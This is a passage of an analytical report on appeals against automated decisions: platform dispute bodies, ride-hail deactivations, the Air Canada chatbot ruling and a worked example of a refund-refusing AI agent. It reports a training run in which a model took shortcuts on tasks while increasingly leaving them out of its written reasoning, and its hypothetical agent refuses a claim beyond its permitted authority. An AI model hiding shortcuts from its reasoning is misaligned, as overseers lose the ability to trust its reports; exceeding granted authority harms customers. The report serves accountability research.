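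Disputes in which users want their own post or account back are different, because both the platform and the user can put their case. A mistaken ruling also does less damage, since the platform can act again if the user breaks the rules again. To prevent platforms from winning these disputes by doing nothing, a ruling should be binding if the reviewer has examined the content, unless the platform challenges it in court at its own expense within 28 days, the deadline suggested for Robodebt.

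### What should happen after a default

In an ordinary court, a defendant who doesn't turn up can lose by default and have to pay, so most defendants turn up. Under the DSA, a platform that defaults loses little beyond the fee, and it may even prefer to default if it doesn't want an outsider to examine the case.

Restoring the account automatically after every default would go too far. In the suspensions it did examine, Appeals Centre Europe found that the platform was wrong 35% of the time. If the roughly 5,000 default cases were similar, about 1,750 users who should have their accounts back would stay suspended if platforms ignored every default. Restoring every account would also readmit about 3,250 users who should have stayed suspended, possibly including people who run scams. The real split could be quite different, because the platforms chose which cases to send and may have sent the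 ones in which they were most confident.

A better rule would treat the default as a provisional ruling. The platform would get a final deadline, say 14 days, to send the content or give a specific reason why the case is outside the law. If it did neither, it would have to restore the account. If it suspected fraud or child abuse, it could keep the account closed while it showed the evidence to a regulator. In most cases the user should be able to download photographs and contacts immediately, since that puts nobody else at risk.

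Regulators could act on defaults without a new law, because platforms already have a duty to engage in good faith. They could publish each platform's default rate and investigate any platform that lets most of its cases lapse. A platform that really can't find the content would then have a reason to fix its records.

The European Commission is looking at the problem but currently has no open case against Meta over content moderation or complaints. Its *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published on 13 November 2026, lists information exchange, fees and the implementation of rulings among five areas that need work. Outside researchers wrote the study, and it doesn't assess whether any platform has broken the law. On 4 December, the Commission asked the public for evidence about how well the DSA, including its dispute system, is working (The Brussels Times,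 *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes*, 2026).

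## Ride-hail drivers removed from the app, with and without a representative

Uber and Lyft can stop a driver from working by blocking the driver's account, which is called deactivation. In 2021 Seattle gave deactivated drivers a representative and a right to arbitration, a private hearing whose result binds both sides. About 80% of the drivers who got this help returned to the app, but half of those who returned had been locked out for at least 111 days.

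### What triggers a deactivation

More than half of the Seattle cases concerned minor problems, such as an expired licence, a scanned copy where the company wanted an original, or a false result from an automated background check. About 44% concerned safety, including passengers' complaints and reports of reckless driving. *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations* (Yoon-Hendricks, 2023) reports that some drivers lost their accounts after accidents that weren't their fault, such as being hit by a drunk driver.

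Software has made some of these decisions alone. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million over deactivations in Europe between 2018 and 2022. CNIL, the French authority that worked on the case, says in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the Dutch regulator found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud or removed them for low ratings. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, two of the triggers for suspension were the software's conclusions that a driver had taken an unnecessary detour to raise the fare or had accepted trips they didn't intend to complete. Both conclusions are guesses about a driver's motives, and a closed road can produce the same data as a dishonest detour. Such a system is closer to an AI agent than nH Predict was, because it acts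 on its own conclusions.

Uber is going to appeal. It says that the fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it never automated permanent deactivations, and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Uber also told the Associated Press the regulator had examined policies the company dropped years ago. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) adds that Uber's current policies include human review and let drivers contest suspensions.

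The regulator and Uber still disagree about whether software closed any accounts permanently. But even a temporary suspension stops all of a driver's income, and 87% of the drivers surveyed in Seattle relied on that income for basic needs. The fine won't compensate anyone for lost work, but a Swiss group that helped the French drivers behind the original complaint is preparing a class action to seek compensation.

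### What the Seattle study found

Seattle's ordinance took effect in July 2021. The Drivers Union, affiliated with a local branch of the Teamsters, ran a resolution centre that represented deactivated drivers. Schwartz, Weber and Brown evaluated the centre for the University of Washington in *Deactivation with and without Representation* (2023). They analysed about 1,420 of its cases from July 2021 to January 2023, surveyed 134 drivers and held focus groups with 16.

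A driver could already contest a deactivation by phoning Uber or Lyft or visiting a local office, but the researchers concluded that these channels were often unhelpful, particularly for immigrants who didn't speak English as a first language. The union took over most of the work of contesting deactivations, and *FareShare* (Rao, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes the process it now uses. A driver can phone, email, fill in a web form or walk into the office. A representative, often one who speaks the driver's language, then spends up to an hour finding out what happened and collecting evidence. The union's lawyers ask the company for its reasons, try to negotiate, and go to arbitration if that fails, though most cases settle before then.

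This should help people who are too worn out to ask for a review, because the driver has to object only once and somebody else follows up. The union also counts it as a success when a driver the company was right to remove finally understands why.

Anwar Abdella's case shows how slow the process could still be. He had driven for Uber for nearly ten years when, he says, two drunk passengers attacked him in September 2022. He drove off without them, and they called the police, who soon dropped the matter. Uber blocked his account anyway and, he says, ignored his messages. With the centre's help, he got a response in March 2023, and Uber reactivated his account that August, about 11 months after the incident. He still couldn't work until Uber processed his updated documents.

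### How much of the 80% is due to representation

The 80% overturn rate covers only drivers who got help, and it leaves out many others, as such rates usually do. Drivers who had resolved their problem with Uber directly had no reason to visit the centre, and others never heard of it. Rao and colleagues say at one point that platforms overturn 80% of deactivations upon appeal, without mentioning there that these drivers had a representative.

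Many drivers might have returned to the app without a representative. A driver whose licence has expired can renew it, and the original deactivation wasn't wrong. But paperwork problems can't explain the whole result. About 56% of cases didn't concern safety. Even if all of those drivers were reactivated, reaching 80% overall would require reactivations in 24 of the remaining 44 cases in every 100. So at least about 55% of the safety cases also led to reactivation, if the published percentages describe the same set of cases.

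The survey gives some evidence that drivers found the union easier to deal with than the companies. Drivers Union's *UW study* (2023), a press release, reports that 80% said they could reach a helpful representative at the centre, while only 23% strongly agreed that they could work with Uber and Lyft to resolve an unjust termination. There is probably a real difference, but it is smaller than these figures suggest, because reaching somebody helpful is a lower bar than strongly agreeing that a dispute can be resolved.

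The union had a stake in the results because it ran the service being evaluated, but the university and the think tank New America funded the research. The union also helped the researchers find drivers for the survey and focus groups, so satisfied clients may be overrepresented. The 80% figure is less exposed to this bias than the survey because it appears to come from case records.

The study also found that Uber and Lyft deactivated white drivers and drivers of colour at similar rates, but that more of the drivers of colour got their accounts back. The researchers inferred that the companies were removing drivers of colour more often for problems that could be resolved, which is reasonable if both groups brought a similar mix of cases to the centre. But 83% of the drivers surveyed didn't speak English as a first language. If fluent speakers settled their easy cases by phone and brought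 only the hard ones to the centre, the same gap in reinstatements could appear without any bias in the deactivations. Lyft similarly objected that the study looked only at the centre and ignored the other ways to request a review.

To measure how much a representative helps, the centre could use a lottery to choose which drivers to represent whenever it has more than it can help at once, then compare how many drivers with and without a representative are back at work after a month.

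### Washington's statewide system and the cases it leaves out

Washington State replaced Seattle's scheme with a similar one for deactivations from January 2023 onwards, and hired the same union to run it. *Driver Resource Center and Deactivation Protections*, a guide from the state's Department of Labor & Industries, sets out the rules. Drivers can appeal if they lose access for three or more days in a row. The company must tell them in writing why it blocked them, which policy they broke, when the block started, whether it is permanent and, if not, how they can end it. The notice must also give the union's contact details and tell drivers that, while they are off the app, they can use any paid sick leave they have earned.

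L&I's *Uber drivers in Washington state gain appeal rights under first-in-nation agreement* (2023) describes Uber's appeal process. The company has two weeks to answer a request for information, and the two sides have 30 days to settle informally. If they don't settle, the case goes to an outside panel, where Uber has to prove **just cause**, meaning a fair reason for the deactivation. Drivers who win can collect lost earnings. The panel can make binding decisions, unlike the EU's dispute bodies for social media.

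Drivers can't appeal if the company deactivated them over an allegation of discrimination, harassment, physical or sexual assault, or deliberate fraud. The company and the union can agree to exclude other kinds of deactivation.

This is the worst flaw in Washington's system. The exclusion depends on what somebody alleges, so a false accusation takes away the driver's chance to show that it is false. If Abdella's passengers had told Uber that he had attacked them, the state's rules would have left him to argue with Uber on his own. Drivers told the researchers that passengers sometimes invent complaints, and Abdella suggested that some do it to get a refund. The fraud exclusion is also troubling, because Uber's software acted by itself on suspected fraud in Europe.

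The exclusions are there to protect passengers, and a company shouldn't have to leave a man accused of assault on the road while a panel finds a date. That justifies blocking him immediately, but it doesn't justify refusing him a hearing afterwards. The state's rule for alleged drink or drug use is much better, since it rules out an appeal only during an active investigation of up to 10 business days. (L&I's description of the Uber agreement is stricter and simply lists driving under the influence among the things drivers can't appeal.)

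### New York's 90% and 95%

New York has two figures for how often deactivated Uber drivers get back to work, and they appear to contradict each other. The Independent Drivers Guild (IDG), a workers' organisation partly funded by Uber, helps drivers take their cases to a review panel that it developed with the company. The Asian American Legal Defense and Education Fund (AALDEF), a civil rights group, analysed a survey by the New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which was campaigning for a just-cause law. Khafagy (2025), in *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft’s ‘Unfair’ Driver Deactivation Practices*, reports both sets of results:

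| | IDG | AALDEF |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers counted | Everyone whose case the guild opened in 2024 | 154 surveyed Uber drivers who had appealed |
| How they appealed | Through the guild | Through the guild or directly to Uber |
| Result | 90% back on the app, over 4,000 people | 95% still locked out |

Both could be true because they count different people. A driver who gets back to work in a week is deactivated only for that week, but one who loses can stay deactivated for years. One driver, Ousmane Diallo, told a city hearing that he had been locked out of his account since 2018. So a survey of deactivated drivers will find far more people whose appeals failed. The guild's figure leaves out drivers who never reached the guild and those accused of crimes such as theft or assault, who can't use its panel.

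The survey's respondents probably didn't all come from the guild's 2024 cases. If the 4,000 reinstated drivers were 90% of those cases, about 444 drivers lost. The survey included about 146 drivers who were still locked out and eight who weren't. If they all came from the guild's cases, 33% of the drivers who lost took part, compared with 0.2% of those who won, which would make the losers more than 160 times as likely to respond. More likely, many of the 146 had appealed directly to Uber or had lost their accounts in earlier years. A newly deactivated driver can't work out her chances from either the guild's 90% or the survey's results.

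The results for Lyft were even worse, with 98% of the 86 drivers who appealed remaining locked out, according to Work-Bites' *NYC App-Based Drivers*. *Driven Out By AI*, a survey of 727 deactivated drivers across the United States by the campaign group Action Center on Race and the Economy, describes the appeals process as broken. The same caution applies to this survey.

Lyft told Khafagy that the New York survey "isn't grounded in reality", and that a second member of its safety team reviews the evidence when a driver objects. It added that unnecessary deactivations hurt its business. The harm is probably small in a city where another driver can take the trip. Uber said that fewer than 2% of its New York drivers were permanently deactivated in the first half of 2025, mostly for fraud or safety incidents. That figure excludes temporary suspensions, so it presumably leaves out a driver who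 returns after 111 days.

The city could settle much of this by making companies report every deactivation in a given year, whether the driver appealed, and when, if ever, the driver returned. Colorado already requires periodic reports on deactivations.

### New York's just-cause law

When Khafagy was writing in October 2025, New York's city council was considering a bill to stop the apps from deactivating drivers without just cause. The bill would also have let drivers deactivated within the previous six years ask for their accounts back. The guild opposed the bill because it thought this would undermine the guild's own process.

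New York City now has a law against wrongful deactivations, and Uber sued in June 2026 to block its enforcement. Uber argues that the law would unconstitutionally force it to keep drivers it doesn't want and would shield dangerous ones, according to The News International's *Uber sues NYC, claiming new 'driver protection law' risks rider safety* (2026). Lyft also sued, according to Reuters' *Lyft, Uber sue New York City to block driver retention law* (2026). A separate law requires delivery apps to be more open about why they remove workers, and Uber, Instacart and Amazon are suing over it too (Lebowitz (2026), in *Mamdani Administration Battling Yet Another Suit By Delivery Apps Fighting Worker Protections*).

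### What back pay restores

Getting an account back doesn't replace the income a driver lost while it was blocked. Seattle's rules therefore included a formula for back pay, and the union still uses it in the statewide system:

*back pay = (earnings in the 12 weeks before deactivation ÷ 84) × days deactivated, plus 12% interest*

Suppose Amina earned $8,400 through Uber in the 12 weeks before it blocked her, or $100 a day. After 111 days, Uber would owe her $11,100 and roughly $200 in interest, if each day's pay earns interest from the day she lost it. Averaging her income is fair here because nobody can look up what she would have earned if Uber had let her work. It was disastrous in Robodebt, where Australia's government used an average in place of real earnings that it could have looked up. The formula could still underpay Amina if she was ill or on holiday for some of those 12 weeks.

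If the company won't supply the driver's earnings record or accept the driver's own, the formula uses $200 a day. For a driver like Amina, withholding the records would double what Uber owes, so it has a good reason to cooperate. But if she had averaged $260 a day, Uber would save $60 a day by withholding them. The rule would work better if the driver got whichever amount was higher.

Rao and colleagues report that the union has helped more than 1,400 drivers return to work since the laws took effect, and that drivers have recovered about $3.5 million. That averages $2,500 per returning driver, which would cover a 111-day suspension only for someone who had been earning about $23 a day. The comparison is rough, because the 111 days come from the early Seattle cases and later ones may have been quicker. Some drivers also weren't owed anything, because the company had been right to block them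 until they renewed a document. Even so, many drivers seem to have recovered only a small part of what they lost. Most cases end in a settlement, and a driver who has earned nothing for months may well accept less money to return to work sooner.

### FareShare and the cost of proving a loss

The formula is simple, but it requires 12 weeks of earnings records, and a deactivated driver may be locked out of the app that holds them. Union staff used to photograph each week's earnings on the driver's phone, type the numbers into a spreadsheet and work out the interest separately. If a week was missing, the driver had to come back for another appointment.

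FareShare, a tool that Rao and colleagues built with the union, automates this. After six months of discussions with the union's organisers, they extended FairFare, an existing program that collects trip records from drivers who agree to share them. The driver signs in to Uber or Lyft through FareShare, and Argyle, an outside data company, copies the trip history to a database within 24 hours. A lawyer enters the deactivation date, and FareShare calculates the lost wages and produces a report for arbitration.

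The union tried the tool for three months from 31 December 2024, during which 122 users connected 178 accounts. The researchers visited the office in March to watch people use it and to interview them.

| Task | Before | With FareShare |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting the driver's earnings | 20–25 minutes | 2–3 minutes |
| Preparing the report | 2–3 hours | about 2 minutes |

It also removed the copying errors, and the records had other uses. In one case, Lyft or Uber had left a trip out of its figures, and the union's lawyers used the location data to show that the trip had taken place in Vancouver, Washington.

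The tool failed to transfer data from about 20% of the accounts, and the union had nobody who could fix the problem. Uber sometimes sent drivers a security warning about a sign-in from the wrong city, which frightened people who were already afraid of losing access. Drivers also had to click to share their data with the union, and some missed that step. Organisers wanted sharing to be automatic, with trusted staff explaining it in person, but this would weaken a protection for people who may fear retaliation. The staff kept taking screenshots in case the tool failed or the lawyers needed more evidence.

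The reported time saving of over 95% comes from observation and staff estimates of how long the work took before, and only two lawyers rated how easy the tool was to use. The study also doesn't show that drivers recovered more money or returned sooner. A faster report could help with both, since one of the lawyers said Lyft typically wouldn't respond in negotiations until it had the earnings data. But saving three hours won't shorten a 111-day delay much if most of it is spent waiting for the company.

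Lyft and Uber already have all of these figures. The law could require them to send each driver a complete earnings record with the deactivation notice, so a union wouldn't need to extract the data through a third party.

### Keeping the account open during the appeal

The simplest way to prevent lost income is to delay the deactivation until somebody has heard the appeal. Whether this is safe depends on the accusation. Let *p* be the chance that the driver did nothing wrong, *w* the driver's earnings per day, and *h* the harm that a guilty driver would do per day on the road. Keeping the account open is better, on average, when

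*p × w > (1 − p) × h*

If *p* is 80% and Amina earns $100 a day, the account should stay open as long as a guilty driver would do less than $400 of harm a day. A driver with a slightly low rating falls far below that, and one who assaults passengers is far above it. So a single rule for every deactivation will either starve innocent drivers or endanger passengers. Uber's objection to being forced to keep dangerous drivers is a good argument against keeping every account open, but it says little about drivers who have poor ratings. A more sensible arrangement would go by the type of case:

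| Reason for deactivation | What happens until the appeal ends |
|---|---|
| Low ratings | The driver keeps working |
| Suspected fare fraud | The driver keeps working, and the company holds back the disputed fares |
| Expired document | The company warns the driver weeks ahead, and restores access on the day it gets a valid one |
| Alleged assault or drunk driving | The company blocks the account at once and must decide within 10 working days |

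Uber says that regulations force it to restrict drivers whose documents aren't in order, so the third row relies on an early warning. In the last row, the company could owe the driver average daily earnings for each day from the eleventh until it decides. Some of that money would go to drivers who turn out to be guilty, which is a drawback, but the company could avoid paying by deciding on time.

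Back pay is still necessary for drivers who are blocked and later win their appeals, but it comes too late for someone who has missed the rent. In the meantime, a driver may have to borrow money or sell the car.

### Token reviewers and the EU's new rules

A company can also put a person in charge of deactivations without changing much. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the cases of drivers whom Uber had dismissed for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the software's findings, but the court decided that their involvement was little more than symbolic. It treated the dismissals as automated decisions, so Uber had to explain them to the drivers. European data protection law gives people extra rights against fully automated decisions, and the ruling stops a company from avoiding those rights by having an employee approve whatever the software suggests.

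The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, goes further. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, point out that only a human may decide to suspend or fire a worker. Article 11 of the Directive then deals with what happens next:

- The platform must give written reasons for restricting, suspending or closing an account, at the latest on the day the decision takes effect.
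- It must name a contact person with the competence, training and authority to discuss the decision.
- If the worker asks for a review, the platform must send a precise written reply within two weeks.
- If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks or, where that isn't possible, pay adequate compensation. It must also change the system, or stop using it, if that is needed to prevent similar decisions.

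The last duty is unusual and valuable because one driver's appeal can help everyone the same software might block. The two-week deadline should also help. If Amina had asked for a review on the first day and the platform had restored her account on the fourteenth, she would have lost about $1,400 instead of $11,100.

But the Directive doesn't require the platform to keep the account open during the review. It is also unclear whether a platform that restores an account after two weeks has fully corrected its decision or still owes the driver for the lost time. Governments should settle this in national law by requiring back pay, preferably with a formula as definite as Seattle's. The platform also conducts the first review itself, and the Directive doesn't guarantee drivers a service like the Drivers Union's, although it lets workers' representatives take legal action for them.

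EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline. Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden had written parts of it into law, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, reports that unions fear some governments will use the change to weaken existing labour law.

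On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026)). It can take countries that missed the deadline to the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine them. Until a country passes its own law, drivers there generally can't enforce the Directive against a private company. If Uber blocks a driver in Berlin, the driver has to rely on data protection law and existing German employment law.

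## A refund refused by an AI agent and the records an appeal needs

In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02 to a passenger whom its website chatbot had misled about refunds. The passenger had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Customers who are refused a refund by an AI agent rarely have such evidence, because they can't see most of what the agent does, so their appeal depends on the records the company has kept.

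### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's ruling in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerns a trip to Toronto. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounted for travel after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a web page that said they could not. Moffatt booked the flights, applied on 17 November and spent the winter exchanging emails with the airline.

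In February 2023 Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said it had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The internal complaint had therefore uncovered the mistake and may have helped later passengers, but Air Canada still would not pay Moffatt the refund. It offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt didn't accept.

Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, meaning that a business carelessly gave wrong information to someone who reasonably relied on it and lost money. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. He saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another.

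Air Canada also damaged its case by not producing documents. It relied on the terms of its contract but never supplied them, so Rivers rejected that defence. It also gave no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been. Rivers drew an **adverse inference**, assuming that the missing evidence would not have helped the airline, and accepted Moffatt's figure of $380 a flight. Air Canada had to pay, unlike social media platforms, which can withhold a post from an EU dispute body and then ignore its ruling.

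The case was worth bringing only because the tribunal was cheap. The damages were $650.88, which wouldn't have bought much of a lawyer's time. The tribunal hears claims of up to $5,000, according to Lerners LLP's *it was my chatbot not me*. Moffatt had no lawyer, Rivers decided the case on paper, and the airline had to repay the $125 in fees. The ruling still took 15 months from when Moffatt first applied.

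Moffatt should have received $670.88, slightly more than the tribunal awarded. The two ticket prices in the ruling add up to $1,640.36, but the tribunal used $1,630.36, and it made another $10 error in adding up the discounted fare to Toronto. Both errors favoured the airline. Readers can find them because the ruling lists every number the tribunal used.

### From advice to action

The Air Canada chatbot gave bad advice, but it didn't decide anything. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay for mistakes like this, where chatbots invent answers that sound like policy. The law on agents is less settled, and PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) calls liability to consumers "wide open". The Dutch fine against Uber came from a regulator, so it doesn't settle what a company owes an individual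 customer.

Rivers's reasoning should cover the simplest case, in which a shop's own agent refuses a refund. The shop has refused it, whatever software it used. Finding out what happened is much harder for the customer.

Suppose Leila orders a $240 coffee machine from an online shop on 3 March, and it arrives on 12 March. On 8 April she writes that the tank leaks and that she would like her money back. The shop's AI agent then does five things:

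1. It reads her message and files it as a return of unwanted goods.
2. It looks up the order and takes 3 March as the starting date.
3. It applies the shop's policy, which gives customers 30 days from delivery to return unwanted goods, and finds that 36 days have passed.
4. It asks a fraud model to score the claim. The score is 0.71, and the shop refuses anything above 0.6.
5. It sends a refusal, closes the case and marks Leila's account as high risk.

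The agent tells Leila in one sentence that her request is outside the 30-day return period. At least five decisions led to that answer, and most of them were flawed.

| Step | What went wrong | What the shop should keep |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the message | A leaking machine is faulty, and the policy allows 12 months for faulty goods | Leila's exact words, any attachments and the category the agent chose |
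| Looking up the order | The agent used the order date instead of the delivery date | Which database it searched, when, and the full result |
| Applying the policy | Nothing, given the wrong category and date | The text of the policy in force that day |
| Scoring the fraud risk | The model counted two refunds to a neighbour in the same building | The facts that went into the model, its version, the score and the limit |
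| Refusing | The shop lets the agent refuse claims by itself only up to $100 | The agent's permissions, the message it sent and every change it made to the account |

The shop also needs to record which version of the agent's own model was running and what instructions it had. A long chain of steps goes wrong more often than any single step in it. If each of the five steps is right 98% of the time, and mistakes at one step don't affect the others, all five are right only about 90% of the time (0.98⁵). Some of the mistakes in the other 10% will make no difference to the customer, but whoever reviews an appeal has to be able to find the ones that do.

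The shop should save the values themselves, because a link to the order database or the policy page will show whatever is there on the day of the appeal. It should also save the result of every step. If the model's maker withdraws the model, nobody can rerun the agent exactly, but a person can still check the saved steps by hand. These records need little space. If one run takes up 50 kilobytes, a million runs take up 50 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card.

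### How a reviewer would rerun the case

Before anyone defends the refusal, the reviewer should start by running the saved inputs through the same versions of the software to see whether the agent refuses the refund again. If it doesn't, either the record is incomplete or the agent's answer depends partly on chance, as language models' answers often do.

The next step is to correct the mistakes and run the case again. In this example, removing the neighbour's refunds lowers the score to 0.32.

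| What the reviewer corrects | Time taken | Time allowed | Fraud score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36 days | 30 days | 0.71 | Refused |
| The date | 27 days | 30 days | 0.71 | Refused |
| The type of claim | 36 days | 12 months | 0.71 | Refused |
| The neighbour's refunds | 36 days | 30 days | 0.32 | Refused |
| The date and the neighbour's refunds | 27 days | 30 days | 0.32 | Refund |
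| All three | 27 days | 12 months | 0.32 | Refund |

Correcting one mistake won't get Leila her refund. If she sends proof that the machine arrived on 12 March, she fully answers the reason she was given, but a reviewer who changes only the date and reruns the case will refuse her again for a different reason. So the reviewer has to look for every mistake before rerunning the case, and the original refusal should list every ground the shop relies on. Otherwise the shop can save one for a later refusal, much as UnitedHealth allegedly met each successful appeal with a new refusal.

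Rerunning the software doesn't help with the last mistake in the list. If the agent had no authority to refuse a $240 claim, someone with that authority must make a new decision, even if the agent was right.

### Why the agent's written reasoning isn't enough

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This text may be an incomplete or wrong account of the model's steps, so it may not be a reliable record of the decision, even though it is easy to read and a shop can save it at no extra cost.

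*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (scoring well without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. If those signs track the number of shortcuts, the number that the reasoning didn't mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without the penalty, mentions stayed about constant, so the penalty probably caused the change.

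This was a small training run that wasn't used in any released model, and it doesn't show how often a refund agent leaves out a step. But a shop could unintentionally create similar pressure by training its agent to write reasoning that managers find acceptable. The agent may then learn to write about the return period and leave out the fraud score.

The agent's reasoning is still worth keeping because it can help the reviewer find mistakes, such as giving 3 March as the delivery date. But the reviewer can't conclude that the fraud score played no part just because the reasoning doesn't mention fraud. The score and the order record come from other programs, so the shop can log them directly instead of relying on the agent's account of them.

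### What it means for a decision to be wrong

Machine learning researchers have worked much more on recourse, which would tell Leila how to get a refund next time, than on helping people contest wrong decisions. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) attribute this partly to a lack of formal definitions, and they supply some in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. Their main examples are loans and cheating in exams, but the definitions also fit the fraud check.

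Let *y* be 1 if a claim is fraudulent and 0 if it is honest. The shop can't observe *y*, so it relies on facts about the customer, *x*. Let *p(x)* be the true probability of fraud for a claim with those facts, and let *τ* be the limit above which the shop refuses, here 0.6. There are then three decisions to compare:

- The **normatively correct** decision is to refuse if *y* = 1.
- The **epistemically correct** decision is to refuse if *p(x)* > *τ*.
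- The **actual** decision is to refuse if *p̂(x̃)* > *τ*, where *p̂* is the model's estimate and *x̃* is what the shop has on file.

A decision is normatively contestable if it differs from the first of these, and epistemically contestable if it differs from the second. If 0.32 is about right for Leila's true record, the fraud decision about her is contestable in both senses. Omar is also honest, but he has asked for refunds on nine of his last ten orders. Perhaps 70% of claims from people with such a record are fraudulent. In that case the model's estimate is correct, and the shop has still refused an honest man. Any shop that sets a limit accepts that it will refuse some honest customers like Omar.

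Both definitions hold the company to its own aims and limit. Freiesleben and colleagues chose this approach because most disputes end in negotiation and a company can't easily reject its own principles. Somebody who thinks the limit of 0.6 is far too low therefore needs a different argument.

*Contestable AI by Design* (2023), by Alfrink and colleagues, allows for that argument. It defines contestability as protection against "fallible, unaccountable, illegitimate, and unjust algorithmic decision-making", achieved by ensuring that a human can intervene. Under this definition, Leila could object to any fraud score that uses street addresses. Huang and Grote quote the definition in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) but prefer a narrower one, in which contestability means giving people information they can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked.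 They argue that defending a model's use on the whole population requires other information and is mostly a job for experts. The narrower definition is more useful for writing a refusal letter, but an appeal system also needs the wider one, because the address rule will affect the next tenant too.

### Why standard explanations fall short

The most popular kind of explanation for an automated decision is a **counterfactual**, which tells the person what small difference would have changed the result. Leila's might be that she would have passed the fraud check with two refunds on file instead of three. She might reply that two customers who differ by a single refund deserve the same treatment. Even if she is right, this shows only that one of the two decisions is wrong, and perhaps the shop should have refused the customer with two refunds as well.

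Freiesleben and colleagues prove results of this kind for counterfactuals and two other standard methods, LIME and Anchors. LIME estimates whether each fact makes the result more or less likely in cases close to the person's own, and Anchors searches for a few facts that almost determine the result by themselves. One of these explanations may clash with common sense, for example by showing that a bank's model favours people who ask for larger loans. Even if common sense is right, the clash proves only that the model makes an error somewhere near the person's case. Most models do, so this doesn't justify reversing the decision.

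Huang and Grote raise a different problem, that many counterfactuals are true at once and the company chooses which one to give. Some philosophers call it "explanation hacking" when the company chooses one that serves its own interests. A rejected job applicant may also need a combination of changes to expose the fault. Perhaps changing only her race or only her sex would have made no difference, but a white man with her CV would have got an interview. With *n* suspect facts there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to test, or 1,023 for ten facts. Likewise, no single correction reverses Leila's refusal.

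Counterfactuals are also an indirect way to find wrong data. Huang and Grote imagine a bank that refuses Aisha a mortgage because its file overstates her debts relative to her income. A counterfactual would reveal the mistake only if it happened to mention that ratio. The bank would do much better to show her the file and ask whether it is correct. Leila's shop could do the same before refusing any refund. Its agent could tell her that its records show delivery on 3 March and three refunds at her address, and ask whether that is right. Her reply would expose two of the three mistakes without an appeal.

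Huang and Grote still see a use for counterfactuals, because an applicant has good grounds for demanding a review if changing only her race would have changed the result. They suggest letting people ask the model a limited number of their own what-if questions, with help from a case worker who knows the field. The union's representatives do something similar for drivers in Washington State, though they ask the company rather than its software.

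They also distinguish evidence strong enough to start a review from evidence strong enough to overturn a decision, and their definition requires only the first. That is the right standard for a customer like Leila, who can't prove what the fraud model did because the shop has the file.

### Evidence that should change the decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal by the company's own standards. The simplest is evidence that the decision relied on **incorrect facts**. If Leila shows that two of the refunds weren't hers, and the model would have passed her without them, the shop can't defend the fraud decision without rejecting its own model. To show this, people need to see the data about them and try corrected values in the model.

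**Overruling evidence** is information the system never considered. A student accused of cheating might produce handwritten notes and a version history of the essay. Leila might send a video of the leak. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, with the best possible predictions, considering more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. But the fraud model probably can't process a video, so somebody has to judge how much it should count, and Leila has to explain why it matters.

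The third kind, **predictive multiplicity**, is less familiar. A company that trains a model makes some arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts with. Other choices would have produced models that are about as accurate overall but disagree about particular people. Suppose the shop trains 100 such models, and 70 of them refuse a certain customer while 30 accept him. If the facts warrant a refusal, 30 models are wrong about him, and if they don't, 70 are. So

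*chance that a randomly chosen model is wrong ≥ the smaller of the two shares*

which is 30% here. The result assumes that the facts on file are correct and that the shop has no good reason to think its own model is better than the rest.

A figure of 30% is a good reason for a person to review the claim, but it seems too weak to reverse the refusal alone. Near 50%, the refusal is little better than a coin toss. Even if all 100 models agree, they could all be wrong, for example by refusing Leila because of her neighbour's refunds. Training 100 models would also be a heavy burden for a small shop. Running the agent 100 times on the same file is cheaper and shows whether its answer varies by chance, but it can't show what an equally good model would have decided.

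Freiesleben and colleagues argue that people in the EU may already have a right to much of this. Under the GDPR, people can express their point of view about a fully automated decision, which could include sending new evidence. Under one of its recitals, companies should also correct inaccurate data and minimise errors.

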